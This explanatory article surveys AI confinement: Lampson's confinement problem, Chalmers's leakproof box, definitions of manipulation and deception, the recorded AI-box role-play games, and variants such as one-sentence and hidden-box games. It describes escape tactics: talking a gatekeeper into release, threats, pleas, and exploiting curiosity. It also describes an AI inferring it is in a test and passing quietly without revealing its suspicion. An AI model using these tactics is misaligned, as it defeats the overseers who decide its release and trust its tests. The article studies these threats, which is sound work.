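# Messages from a confined AI to its captors: persuasion, deception and safeguards

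## Why would a confined AI be allowed to send messages at all?

AI confinement, or AI boxing, means running an AI system so that it can affect the world only through routes its makers permit. The people who hold such a system are its captors, and a captor with the power to release it is a gatekeeper. The permitted route is usually text that the system writes and somebody reads. Researchers have proposed confining systems whose aims they cannot yet verify, so they can study a system or get some work out of it before deciding whether to trust it.

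A message that is useful to a captor also influences that captor. A confined AI could use its messages to argue for its own release, or to mislead its captors about its aims or the effects of its advice. Captors could remove this risk by allowing no messages, but then they would have little reason to run the AI.

### From leaking programs to untrusted AI

The problem is older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program did not pass the data to its owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent such leaks, but Lampson rejected this total isolation as impractical. Some output also has to leave for ordinary business reasons. For instance, the owner needs a copy of the bill, and the program could encode confidential data in the amount.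 If the customer would accept any of 1,000 plausible amounts, a single bill can carry about ten bits, the information in ten yes-or-no answers. A stricter format for bills would reduce the leak. To remove it, Lampson proposed that the customer calculate the bill and that the service only accept or refuse the job.

That remedy does not transfer to AI. A customer can fill in the bill because they can know beforehand what it should contain, whereas captors question an AI because they do not know the answer. Lampson's customer fears that an accomplice outside will receive the secret, but a confined AI's message might harm the captor who receives it. Lampson also noted that a program can injure its customer by performing worse than advertised, and that there seemed to be no general technical cure short of certifying the program. The customer at least keeps the wrong outputs as evidence, but a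 captor who reads advice beyond their own expertise may not recognise a wrong output.

The idea of confining a machine because of its possible motives came later. Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that people could confine machines of more than human ability and study their outputs. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy based the case for confinement on testing. They argued that nobody can be certain what capabilities and motivations an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) will have, so a prudent team will test it heavily before use, and the tests become hazardous if the system is as intelligent as the testers. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard (2025) describes a more recent proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali for Guillotine, a software layer for isolating powerful models on hardware with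 no connection to outside networks, with fail-safes comparable to the containment structures of a nuclear plant.

Few of the AI systems that people use every day are strictly confined. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the idea of boxing rather quaint, since AI companies now work hard to connect their systems to the internet and to people's email. The problem of reading an untrusted system's messages also arises without strict confinement, but the boxed case is useful because the messages are the only thing to worry about.

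### The leakproof box

The philosopher David Chalmers examined the dilemma in 2010. He began by proposing that designers first run an AI system in a virtual world, a simulated environment where they can watch what it does, because even designers who have tried to build a benign system will want to check it before giving it access to the real world. In the ideal case, which Chalmers called the leakproof singularity, nothing could get out. "Singularity" here means the rapid growth in machine intelligence that might follow once machines can design better machines.

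Chalmers then argued that the ideal is impossible, or at least pointless. To be useful, or even interesting, a system must have some effect on people. At a minimum, they must observe it, and observation carries information from the simulated world into the real one. The captors also decide whether to release the system. They will presumably keep some means of connecting it to the internet or to machinery, since many of the benefits they hope for depend on such a connection. The system could therefore get out without breaking through any barrier by persuading someone to connect it, perhaps simply by describing what it would accomplish outside, such as curing diseases.

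Refusing to talk to the system would not be enough either. If it had access to human writing, it could model its observers' psychology and behave inside its own world in whatever way would lead them to release it. Chalmers concluded that a leakproof box would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, so captors would have to avoid communication, withhold information about humanity, and leave as few signs as possible that anyone had designed the simulated world. Even that would almost certainly fail against a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. For earlier and weaker systems, Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe them without handing over control. In response, Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) proposed a confinement protocol with the modest aim of delaying harm while people benefited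 from the system.

Useful output influences its reader almost by definition, so that part of Chalmers's argument is hard to dispute. He also made a much larger claim, that a sufficiently intelligent system could find words that would make any given reader release it. He supported this mainly by supposing that such a system could reverse-engineer human psychology. But the ability to predict a person does not guarantee the ability to persuade them. A gatekeeper who has resolved never to open the box may be perfectly predictable and still never open it. Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a role-play game in which one person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, was an early attempt to test the larger claim.

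The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes a version of the dilemma that arises even if the gatekeeper is strong-willed. In this scenario, the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and everyone hopes to get new technology from the arrangement. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, so the AI in effect acts through her. Even if she never releases it, she could build something harmful on its instructions. A box tight enough to prevent this would be "safe but useless".

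This argument is strongest where Alice cannot check what she receives. A computer can verify a mathematical proof step by step and reject a flawed one, whatever its source. But a new drug or machine may have effects that nobody discovers in time. The trade-off between usefulness and safety therefore varies more than the slogan suggests, and depends a good deal on what the captors ask for.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

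Persuasion is influencing what someone believes or does, with or without sound reasons. It can be unobjectionable, as when a confined system asks for two more days of computing time and shows the gatekeeper a checkable calculation of how long the job will take. Manipulation is persuasion that misrepresents facts or exploits biases instead of giving sound reasons. For example, the system might save its request for the end of a long shift and stress an unimportant deadline so that the gatekeeper agrees without thinking it through. Deception is manipulation that aims to make someone believe something false, as when the system reports a nonexistent fault because repairing it would require the extra time.

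These nested definitions follow the scheme that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used for experiments at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails, while a harmful outcome requires that the attempt succeed and that the resulting change go against the person's interests. This distinction is useful to a captor because a failed attempt at manipulation is still evidence about the system that made it.

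Deception seems to require believing one thing and asserting another, and whether AI systems have beliefs is disputed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) therefore uses a definition from Ward and colleagues that depends only on behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts differently depending on whether the proposition is true. Suppose a system always cuts its workload when its sensors show overheating. If it reports overheating while running at full load, it is acting as though its own report were false, so the report is deceptive. Engineers can test for this by changing the sensor readings and watching what the system does. True statements chosen to mislead can also count as deception under this definition. The definition treats persuasion and deception as opposites, whereas the nested scheme makes one a part of the other, but the behavioural test works under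 either usage.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence exerted without the person's full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence. Captors still have to make the distinction, because a system that has found a real flaw in a reactor design should be able to convince them of it. A reader trained to discount every message would dismiss that warning along with the manipulation.

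### What a channel is, and three settings

A channel is the permitted route for messages, and a full description of one specifies who may write, how much, how often and in what form. The AI boxing entry on the online forum LessWrong divides the captors' task into two challenges: keeping the system from interacting with the world, and keeping it from convincing them to let it out. Computers also leak information by routes that nobody intended for communication, which security engineers have to find and close. The subject here is the permitted channel, which would still be a problem if they closed every unintended route.

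It is natural to suppose that a narrow channel is a safe one. Lampson offered a limit on capacity as the cheaper course for customers who could tolerate some leakage, and the most that can leak is then the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this bound on information need not be a bound on harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a customer's record. A strategic one, working with a receiver who shares its sense of what matters, can spend a single bit on whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. To get from low capacity to low harm, a designer must show at least one of the following:

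- The sender is not strategic.
- Sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact.
- The channel is too small to carry even that fact.

The argument does not apply unchanged to messages from a boxed AI, because a captor is not an accomplice trying to decode a secret. But the decision to release the AI is also a single yes or no, and a short message may be enough to sway it. Designs that restrict an AI to a few permitted answers therefore need some other defence as well.

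Channels differ in more than how much information they carry, and discussions of boxed AI often consider three settings. In open conversation, the captor and the system write freely to each other for as long as the captor is willing to read. This setting gives the system the most opportunity to persuade, because it can try an argument, see how the captor responds and change its approach.

Captors can limit a confined AI to answering questions they set, in which case it is called an oracle. They choose the subject and can restrict the length and form of the reply, even to a yes or no. However, they will not hear about anything they did not think to ask about, and the AI still chooses which answer to give.

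In the remaining setting, the system is confined to a game or simulated world, as in Chalmers's proposal, and acts under that world's rules. Anything it writes there to the people who run the world is an in-game message. The system may have no direct evidence that these people exist, and would have to infer their existence and interests from the world around it. A LessWrong post, *the hardcore ai box experiment*, adapts the role-play game to a similar setting, partly to show how much harder the AI's task becomes.

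### Two assumptions behind the worry

A confined AI's messages are a worry mainly if the system wants something its captors would refuse. "Wants" here means that, across a range of circumstances, the system selects outputs that tend to bring about some result, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. The result need not be hostile. Chalmers gave the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and argued that people could not expect to survive such a system in the long run. A system with no aim of this kind can still give bad answers, but it will not systematically choose its errors for their effect on the reader.

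The worry also depends on the system's ability to model its readers well enough to predict which messages will move them. A rough model of the average person might be enough to exploit a common bias, but predicting one wary specialist would require much more. Chalmers advised keeping information about humanity out of the box to prevent such modelling. Developers of today's language models have done the reverse by training them on enormous quantities of human writing. Speed could add to the system's advantage. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a minute of the captors' time would give the prisoner almost two years to compose a reply.

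Captors will seldom know whether the system wants anything they would refuse. They could do without confinement if they were sure it did not. If they were sure it did, they might still want its work, but they would discount whatever it told them about itself. Confinement is mainly for cases where they are unsure. In those cases, the system's messages are part of the evidence about its aims, even though those aims may be shaping the messages.

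## What happened when people played the AI and its gatekeeper?

In the AI-box experiment, two players exchange only text, and the one playing the AI tries to persuade the other, the gatekeeper, to release it. Yudkowsky devised the game in 2002 after repeated arguments with people who thought a sealed computer with a single line to its programmers would be safe. They reasoned that a programmer who did not want to release the AI could always say no. Yudkowsky replied that a mind much more capable than a human one would make the programmer want to release it. Nobody had such a mind to test, so he offered to play the AI himself. If a human could persuade the gatekeeper, a far more capable system presumably could too.

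### The rules and what they test

For the first two games, the players agreed only to play for at least two hours and to keep what they wrote secret. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol. Its rules for the AI player fit the claim that a superhuman AI could take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal, while its rules for the gatekeeper fit the opposing claim that a person who has firmly decided to keep the AI confined cannot be talked out of it.

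The players meet in a private chat channel. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end of the game, the AI player pays a small sum ($10 in the first game and $20 in the second). The protocol allows no other real-world stake. The AI player may promise anything inside the story, but may not offer to pay the gatekeeper $100 after the game or threaten them in real life, because winning that way would not show what words alone can do.

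The gatekeeper must also release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. An AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release in answer to another question. Getting the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a dangerous machine, or to grant an internet connection that a real AI could exploit, is not enough either. This keeps the game to a single question, but it leaves out much of what captors have to fear. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a LessWrong member described losing as the AI after two hours and twenty minutes, even though the gatekeeper had given it access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and allowed it to release tiny robots into the atmosphere. In reality, those concessions might have led to a catastrophe.

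The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the minimum time is up, and cannot stall by making demands that the players cannot act out. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the players pretend a week has passed. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when testing the cure or inspecting the AI's code, on the theory that an advanced system could fake such evidence. The AI player may also lie about the AI's intentions.

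The gatekeeper must reply but may otherwise resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal or stepping out of character. A gatekeeper can therefore win by answering "no" to everything for two hours. Yudkowsky allowed this on purpose because the people he was arguing with had said they would do it. He wrote that the players were trying to settle a disputed question, not to have a fair contest, so a game that one side had no chance of winning would still answer the question.

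The protocol gives one gatekeeper the sole power, and the recognised right, to decide whether to release the AI. Yudkowsky suggested that others try a variant with a committee of gatekeepers.

The most disputed rule forbids either player to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. This secrecy spares them embarrassment, so the AI player can try undignified arguments and the gatekeeper can be as stubborn as they like. Yudkowsky also wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and concluding that they would not have fallen for it. As a partial check, he recommended that the players announce each game in advance and that the loser report the result. That makes it harder for an AI player to invent a victory, though two players could still agree on a false report.

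### The games on record

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. People later began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games after checking that his opponents could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the other two. LessWrong's entry on AI boxing also lists a much longer series played by Justin Corwin. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him, but Corwin approached his own and set no time limit.

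Most of the detailed reports come from Tuxedage, a LessWrong member. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he objected that Yudkowsky's original rules let a gatekeeper type a single letter after every message, or browse social media during the game. His own rules ban multitasking and require the gatekeeper to read and consider what the AI player writes. This changes the question slightly, from whether a person who can ignore the AI will do so to whether a person who pays attention will hold out.

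In 2015 pinkgothic, an experienced online role-player, won as the AI and published the log with the gatekeeper's consent. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch (2024) described releasing an AI played by a housemate called Ra. In the table, a dash means that the players reported no stake or no change to the rules.

| Year | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Rules | Outcome |
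|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | AI player pays $10 on losing | Two-hour minimum and secrecy only | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | AI player pays $20 on losing | Two-hour minimum and secrecy only | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars on losing | – | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace; D. Alex (separate games) | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars on losing | – | Kept in, both times |
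| 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | – | No time limit | Released in many games, but not all |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | A LessWrong member | – | – | Kept in |
| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | – | – | Kept in |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to Tuxedage for playing, $40 more for winning | Stricter attention rules | Released |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 for playing, $750 for winning | Stricter attention rules; gatekeeper decides the facts of the story | Kept in |
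| 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 for playing, $750 for winning | Stricter attention rules | Kept in |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | – | – | Released |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | – | Stricter attention rules; backstory agreed beforehand | Released |
| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | None | No public notice; chat on Discord | Released |

Tuxedage gave his record as three wins and three losses, but one of the wins was as gatekeeper, so he won two of his five games as the AI. Pinkgothic's gatekeeper had not looked at the clock, and released the AI two minutes after their two-and-a-half-hour game should have ended. A computer restart destroyed part of the log, which the players rebuilt from memory. An outside reader accepted the game as a win, but thought that the agreed backstory, in which the gatekeeper led a competent team, might have made the AI seem more trustworthy.

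### What the players reported

Several players found the game much more upsetting than they had expected. Datawitch played for about four hours, then lay face down on the desk until Ra knocked at the door. Pinkgothic was physically shaking. The gatekeeper in Tuxedage's first game won but called the experience emotionally wrecking. People playing the AI suffered too, particularly when they lost. Yudkowsky stopped playing after his two defeats because he disliked what losing had brought out in him, and Tuxedage wrote that some of the permitted tactics disgusted him.

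These reports puzzled many readers, who could not see how mere text could so affect someone who knew the story was made up. The accounts suggest that being involved in the discussion matters more than believing the story. Pinkgothic's gatekeeper had planned to wait out the time limit, but became absorbed in whether to release the AI. The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage had meant to take nothing seriously, and succeeded for a long time. Then Tuxedage found a way to give him a personal interest in the discussion, and he began to weigh the arguments. He thought he had come close to giving in. A real captor would find it harder to justify staying detached, since the reason for running a confined AI is to consider what it writes.

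The AI players prepared to different degrees. Tuxedage wrote scripts in advance because he had no time to think during play. Relying on them lost him the game against the anonymous gatekeeper, who had read his earlier posts, guessed what was coming and prepared some deceptions of his own. Tuxedage had assumed that the gatekeeper would sit passively and be persuaded. Pinkgothic made only a rough plan, expected to lose, and attributed the win partly to luck. Ra had the advantage of knowing datawitch well. But acquaintance can also mislead an AI player. Tuxedage knew Alexei slightly, misjudged his personality, and chose the wrong approach.

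Players' confidence was a poor predictor of the result. Before their games, Alexei put his chance of losing at 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper put his below 1%. Both won, although Tuxedage, who played the AI, had given himself a 90% chance against Alexei and 85% against the anonymous player. Pinkgothic's gatekeeper put the chance of losing at zero and datawitch thought losing was impossible, yet both released the AI. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade you is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. This is probably the most useful point in the players' testimony, because Yudkowsky's original opponents were confident for the same reason.

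The two winning gatekeepers also became more impressed by Tuxedage's skill. Alexei guessed that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% of the time, and the anonymous gatekeeper guessed 90%. Tuxedage was less sure. He wondered whether his earlier win had been luck, and whether people who had paid $300 for a game were inclined to believe they had received something remarkable.

### Did the gatekeepers yield to the AI or to the game?

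Most of the transcripts are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a real AI could have used the winning arguments. *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers an argument that a real AI could not use. The AI player might point out that many people underestimate the danger of AI, and that news of a release in the game would make them take it more seriously. A gatekeeper who shared this concern might then lose on purpose, without being persuaded that releasing a dangerous AI is a good idea.

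The theory is plausible because most of the known players came from a community that worried about AI. Commenters disagreed about whether the rules permit such an argument. It seems to break the ban on real-world considerations, but one commenter defended it as the sort of unforeseen argument the game was supposed to reveal. Another objected that it could not be adapted to a real AI in a box. That objection seems decisive for anyone who wants to learn about captors, because a real gatekeeper cannot warn the public about AI by pretending to release one.

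There is some evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky said that he had used no bribe or clever trick, and had won "the hard way". Shulman, the one gatekeeper who released him in the high-stakes games, said that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and was mainly interested in seeing the methods. If he is right about his own motives, that rules out a bribe, but it suggests that curiosity may have weakened his resistance. Pinkgothic's log is better evidence because anyone can read it. The AI player won that game by appealing to the gatekeeper's compassion for the AI, and the appeal stayed within the story.

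A commenter on datawitch's post proposed a compromise in which a trusted person would read each transcript and publish only the answers to a few questions, such as whether the gatekeeper had taken a bribe or had given in for publicity. Tuxedage had already done something similar. A third party read the log of his win against SoundLogic and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the game with the anonymous gatekeeper. But a transcript can comply with every rule and still contain an argument that would fail outside a game, so a reader would have to be asked about that separately.

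Datawitch defended secrecy on different grounds, saying that the conversation had included things unfit for a public forum and would have gone differently if the players had expected to publish it. Openness does have this drawback, because a gatekeeper who expects an audience has an extra reason not to give in, and an AI player may hold back.

Pinkgothic's log also allowed a small test of Yudkowsky's prediction about sceptics. He had feared that publication would make readers complacent, but their reactions were more mixed. One reader did say they would never have done what the gatekeeper did, yet found the log very convincing as evidence that somebody would release a real AI. Another accepted that the result was genuine and still found it hard to believe.

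Some people wanted the transcripts as a list of tactics to defend against. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a member called Arenamontanus warned against expecting much from this. He said that preparing for an advanced AI by studying human players would be a bit like chimpanzees building a trap for humans that no chimpanzee could work out how to escape. He allowed that the two species share some limitations, so the exercise might help a little.

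### Players, stakes and missing games

The gatekeepers were an unusual group. For his first games, Yudkowsky wanted people who recommended boxing as a strategy and could not imagine being persuaded. Choosing them made sense for refuting their claim, but they were not typical. His later opponents seemed to him merely curious. Tuxedage sold places to the highest bidders, and SoundLogic wanted to play because he could not imagine what sort of argument might work on him. People who pay to find out how they might lose are in a different position from a guard employed to keep an AI confined. This criticism applies less to Corwin's series, since he chose the people to approach, but they still had to agree to play.

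Money may have affected the results. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper stood to gain only $10 or $20, and lost two of the three in which the gatekeeper stood to lose thousands. Shulman thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone who had a meaningful reason outside the game to win. The results fit his view, but there were only five games, each against a different person, and the later gatekeepers also knew that Yudkowsky had won before.

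A real gatekeeper, with much more at stake, would not necessarily be safer than a player, because real stakes push in both directions. Players know that releasing the AI will kill nobody, which makes it easier to give in, but they also know that its cures do not exist, which makes it easier to refuse. A real captor might believe that people were dying because a benign system was locked up. No bet, however large, reproduces both pressures. A large bet makes gatekeepers more careful, but it also gives them a reason to refuse even if they have come to believe that, within the story, release would be right.

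The rules of the game have a similar mixed effect. The AI player has only ordinary human ability and a few hours, but can invent evidence at will, and the gatekeeper is not allowed to leave or consult a friend. Alexei worried enough about the power to invent facts that he had it transferred to the gatekeeper. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, a LessWrong member called Double described losing a game with a plan that relied on the gatekeeper's duty to keep reading. Commenters pointed out that a real gatekeeper would turn away. Had the plan worked, it would have counted as a win, but people would have learned little about boxed AI from it.

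Some games go unreported, and a release makes a better story than a gatekeeper's win. In the discussion of datawitch's post, one commenter suspected that gatekeepers seldom report wins they consider predictable, and mentioned having had one. Another recalled an easy victory over a friend in about 2015. The gatekeeper in the frustrating game with the hospital databases found the game so uninteresting that they declined to write a summary.

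Reporting bias could distort the record badly. Suppose AI players win one game in fifty, and people report every release but only a tenth of the games in which the AI stays in. Fifty games would then produce one reported release and about five reported failures. A reader of those reports would think AI players win about one game in six, roughly eight times the true rate.

Several commenters on datawitch's post offered to bet on themselves as gatekeepers. One offered ten-to-one odds, staking up to $100,000 against an AI player's $10,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. Anyone who expected to win more than about 9% of such games should have expected to profit by accepting. But an AI player might refuse for other reasons, such as finding the game unpleasant or not wanting to risk $10,000. The large stake would also make this gatekeeper harder to persuade than most.

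### What a win proves

Yudkowsky called the game's results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether anecdotal evidence is better than none. It is better than none for the dispute that started the game, which was over the claim that text could not change the mind of a person who had resolved to say no. A single genuine counterexample refutes that claim, and it does not matter that the gatekeeper was unusual or that most other games went the other way.

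A win by the AI is a counterexample to the idea that firm resolve makes everyone immune to persuasion only if the gatekeeper really intended to keep the AI in and changed their mind because of what it said, not because of a bribe or a wish to help the cause. Pinkgothic's game appears to meet these conditions, and readers can judge for themselves. The secret games may meet them too, but believing so requires trusting the players. With these qualifications, the record gives good reason to reject the idea. One commenter on datawitch's post thought this still mattered for AI companies, whose decisions to release a model depend partly on people reading what it writes. Staff who think they can't be persuaded may see no need for any other safeguard.

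If a human playing the AI can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper, a more capable mind would probably succeed more often. But a win does not establish Chalmers's much stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent system could persuade any gatekeeper. The games don't show how many gatekeepers would refuse whatever anyone wrote, or whether greater ability would make any difference to them.

Counting wins also can't establish the chance of a real release. If Yudkowsky's five games had been repeated trials of the same thing, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% (95% confidence interval). More games would narrow the range, but they would still measure how often particular human players persuade particular volunteers in a story, not how often an AI would persuade its captors.

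Even a low release rate would not be very reassuring, because a real gatekeeper has to keep refusing. Datawitch made this point by imagining the same conversation as an eight-hour shift, repeated every day. If each session carried an independent 2% chance of release, the chance of at least one release in fifty sessions would be about 64%. Real sessions would not be independent, because a gatekeeper might grow more resistant with practice, or more tired, and the AI could learn from its failures if it remembered them. A game that lasts one evening cannot show which of these effects would be strongest.

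Another commenter on datawitch's post suggested looking at prisons, where inmates have strong reasons to talk their way out but almost never do. Others replied with recent escapes, though the cases they described did not obviously involve persuading a guard. Unlike the game, prisons have real consequences for the people who open the doors. But the comparison is better evidence about institutions than about individual willpower, because a prison guard can walk away from a conversation or ask a colleague for advice, and usually lacks sole authority to release anyone.

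## What changes when the AI gets one message, or does not know it is in a box?

Members of LessWrong have also proposed games that are much harder for the AI player than the standard two-hour conversation. In one, suggested by Yudkowsky, the gatekeeper can destroy the AI after a single sentence. In another, the AI does not know it is in a box and has to work out that a gatekeeper exists before it can try to persuade one.

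### One sentence before destruction

In Yudkowsky's variant, the gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told their friends that they will do so immediately. But they cannot type before the game begins, so the AI player can prepare one sentence and send it right at the start. The chat system limited a message to about 510 characters, or roughly 90 words. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but thought he would have a decent chance against someone who believed in boxing, if the stakes were high enough to make him play again.

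A LessWrong thread, *AI box*, invited suggestions for the AI's one sentence. Some members wrote openings, while others played gatekeeper and either destroyed the AI or explained why they would wait. Unlike in a proper game, the gatekeepers had nothing at stake and could take as long as they liked. Readers also voted on the replies, and the most active gatekeeper noticed that replies lost votes when they only announced the AI's destruction and gained votes when they gave reasons. The thread is therefore poor evidence of how often a sentence would work, but a useful record of people's reasons for reading on or stopping.

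Threats did badly. Several AI players claimed to have escaped already or to have taken over the gatekeeper's console. Gatekeepers replied that an AI with such power would do better to keep quiet, and that an escaped AI would lose nothing if they destroyed the copy in the box. Threats of later punishment also counted against the AI, because a benign system would be unlikely to make them. One commenter noted that an escaped AI might have a reason to carry out such threats, to frighten gatekeepers in cases where it was still confined, but still advised destroying it, for the same reason people refuse to pay blackmailers.

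Pleas for mercy did little better. Some AI players wrote like a frightened child or asked to live. One gatekeeper found this disturbing from a machine and said even a convincing plea would not outweigh the risk of releasing a dangerous AI. Another thought the approach would work on some people and provoke others to end the game at once, which makes it risky for an AI that knows nothing about its reader.

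Other AI players offered a proof that they were benign, or that they could bind themselves to keep a bargain. One gatekeeper estimated a 3% chance that an AI could bind itself at all and, if it could, a 5% chance that a proof of this would fit into four understandable pages. Together, these estimates give about a 0.15% chance that a genuine short proof exists. The same gatekeeper thought it 99% likely that an AI could write a false proof that they would accept, so seeing a proof should hardly change their mind.

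The AIs that were allowed a second message had mostly opened by giving or promising something valuable. One gatekeeper had spared two AIs, and said that both had seemed to offer an enormous benefit in their first message. Gatekeepers found it hardest to criticise an AI that provided useful information and asked for nothing in return. The gatekeeper who admitted this had no intention of releasing the AI, but had not destroyed it. A bare offer to show the gatekeeper something interesting had mixed results. One gatekeeper allowed the AI a second sentence, and another destroyed it for not showing the thing straight away.

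Generosity is weak evidence of good intentions, however. A dangerous AI that expected to be destroyed could also offer useful information to look worth keeping. One commenter destroyed the generous AI for a different reason, arguing that it is risky even to consider advice from a possibly hostile superintelligence. Another proposed a version in which AI players privately toss a coin to decide whether they are benign or dangerous, and readers try to guess which from the message. Others objected that both kinds of AI would want to get out and would write much the same thing. If so, a gatekeeper could find a message worth answering and still learn nothing from it about whether the system is safe.

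### Why curiosity is the weak point

A captor who wanted to take no chances could receive one message and have a computer destroy the AI automatically. A commenter on *AI box* argued that putting a person in charge implies that the captors want the option of hearing more. Curiosity is hard to train out of a gatekeeper because captors open the channel to learn something. The AI's first sentence only has to make a second seem worth reading, even if it persuades no one to release the AI.

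One LessWrong member expected that if they lost as gatekeeper, it would be because they wanted to see what their opponent would write next. They thought they would give in to this curiosity more easily in a game with low stakes than with a real AI. That is a good reason for caution about the thread, where reading on carried no risk. But a real captor could also keep reading if each additional message seemed like only a small risk. A gatekeeper who has a 10% chance of stopping after each message will read ten on average, which gives the AI time to learn how its reader responds.

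Promising friends to destroy the AI immediately is a sensible defence because it fixes the decision before the AI has written anything. Another LessWrong member suggested a script that would reply to any text by typing the words that destroy the AI. Someone answered that such precautions came closer and closer to not having an unsafe AI in the first place.

Another suggestion was a tournament that would reward gatekeepers for how much they let the AI write before they destroyed it. Gatekeepers who released the AI would lose, but those who destroyed it without reading its messages would rank below those who had read them. This would model a real captor's position better than either Yudkowsky's variant or the standard game, neither of which gives the gatekeeper a reason to want the AI's messages.

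### The hidden box

In *Boxing an AI?*, tailcalled (2015) asked why anyone should tell an AI that it is in a box. The proposal was to connect the AI to a sufficiently advanced computer game, reward it for doing well and watch what it does. Factorio, for example, in which players gather materials and build factories, would test learning, planning and logistics. Developers could later add copies of the AI to see whether they cooperated, and adjust them until they behaved sensibly. The AIs could not try to escape from the box, tailcalled argued, because they would not know about it.

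This resembles the virtual world that Chalmers had considered, but tailcalled soon turned it into a role-play game, the Hardcore AI Box Experiment. It assumes that people are so easy to manipulate that they are worthless as gatekeepers, so the AI should not get to talk to them. A round goes as follows:

1. The gatekeeper chooses something to test, such as reasoning or morality.
2. The gatekeeper invents a world and describes it to the AI player.
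3. The AI player says what the AI does, and the gatekeeper says what it then sees. If the world contains other people, the gatekeeper decides how they work and must keep them consistent.
4. The AI does not know that it is in a box unless it finds a contradiction or some other problem with the world.
5. The AI may try to address the gatekeeper, but this makes sense only once it has inferred that there is one. The gatekeeper does not answer unless a reply would help the test or the AI has persuaded them to give one.
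6. The round ends when the gatekeeper has finished the test, when time runs out, or when the AI has persuaded the gatekeeper to release it.

Suppose a gatekeeper wants to know whether the AI keeps promises when nobody seems to be checking. They describe an island with a lighthouse and a barrel holding 40 litres of oil. The AI has promised to leave half of whatever remains at the end of the week for a keeper on the next island. Its lamp burns three litres a night, so 34 litres should remain after two nights. When the AI measures the oil then, the gatekeeper has lost count and says 36. The AI measures again an hour later and gets 33. A leak could explain the 33 but not the 36, so the AI begins to suspect that somebody is making up the world as they go along.

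The AI can now use its suspicion in two ways. It could arrange stones on the beach into an in-game message to whoever is watching. The gatekeeper would read it but, under the rules, would normally describe only the tide washing the stones away. Or the AI could write no message, guess that the promise is the test, and leave exactly half of the oil. The gatekeeper would then record a pass and never learn that the AI had realized the world was not real.

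If the gatekeeper stays silent, the AI lacks the feedback that makes open conversation so useful to a persuader. But the gatekeeper still reads the stones and may well want to know what the AI would write next. The rule that lets the AI earn a reply therefore leaves that curiosity open to exploitation, as in the one-message game. Even without a reply, the AI might learn something if the gatekeeper became more careful about the oil.

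The role-play version is a flawed test of whether the box can be hidden from an AI, because the human playing the AI knows about the box from the start and has to pretend otherwise. The player can show what an AI might do after working out that it is in a box, but not how likely it would be to work that out.

### Could an AI infer the box?

One commenter on *Boxing an AI?* said that a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice that its computing power was limited and conclude that it was in a box. Another, tailcalled, did not see why that followed, and suggested making processors in the game out of a scarce mineral so that the limit would look natural. Someone replied that such a convenient limit would itself be evidence of a box. tailcalled agreed, but added that the strength of the evidence would depend on what the AI expected an unboxed universe to be like.

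A more general objection was that a safety proposal should not assume an AI will do worse than people, who worked out that nuclear fusion powers the stars without ever seeing inside one and have wondered whether they live in a simulation. Another commenter compared the captors to a three-year-old trying to hide something from an adult, who usually finds out in a way the child could not have anticipated. tailcalled replied that thinking is not magic, and that the AI would probably think of the possibility that it was in a box but would find no evidence for it in a simple world that always obeyed its own laws.

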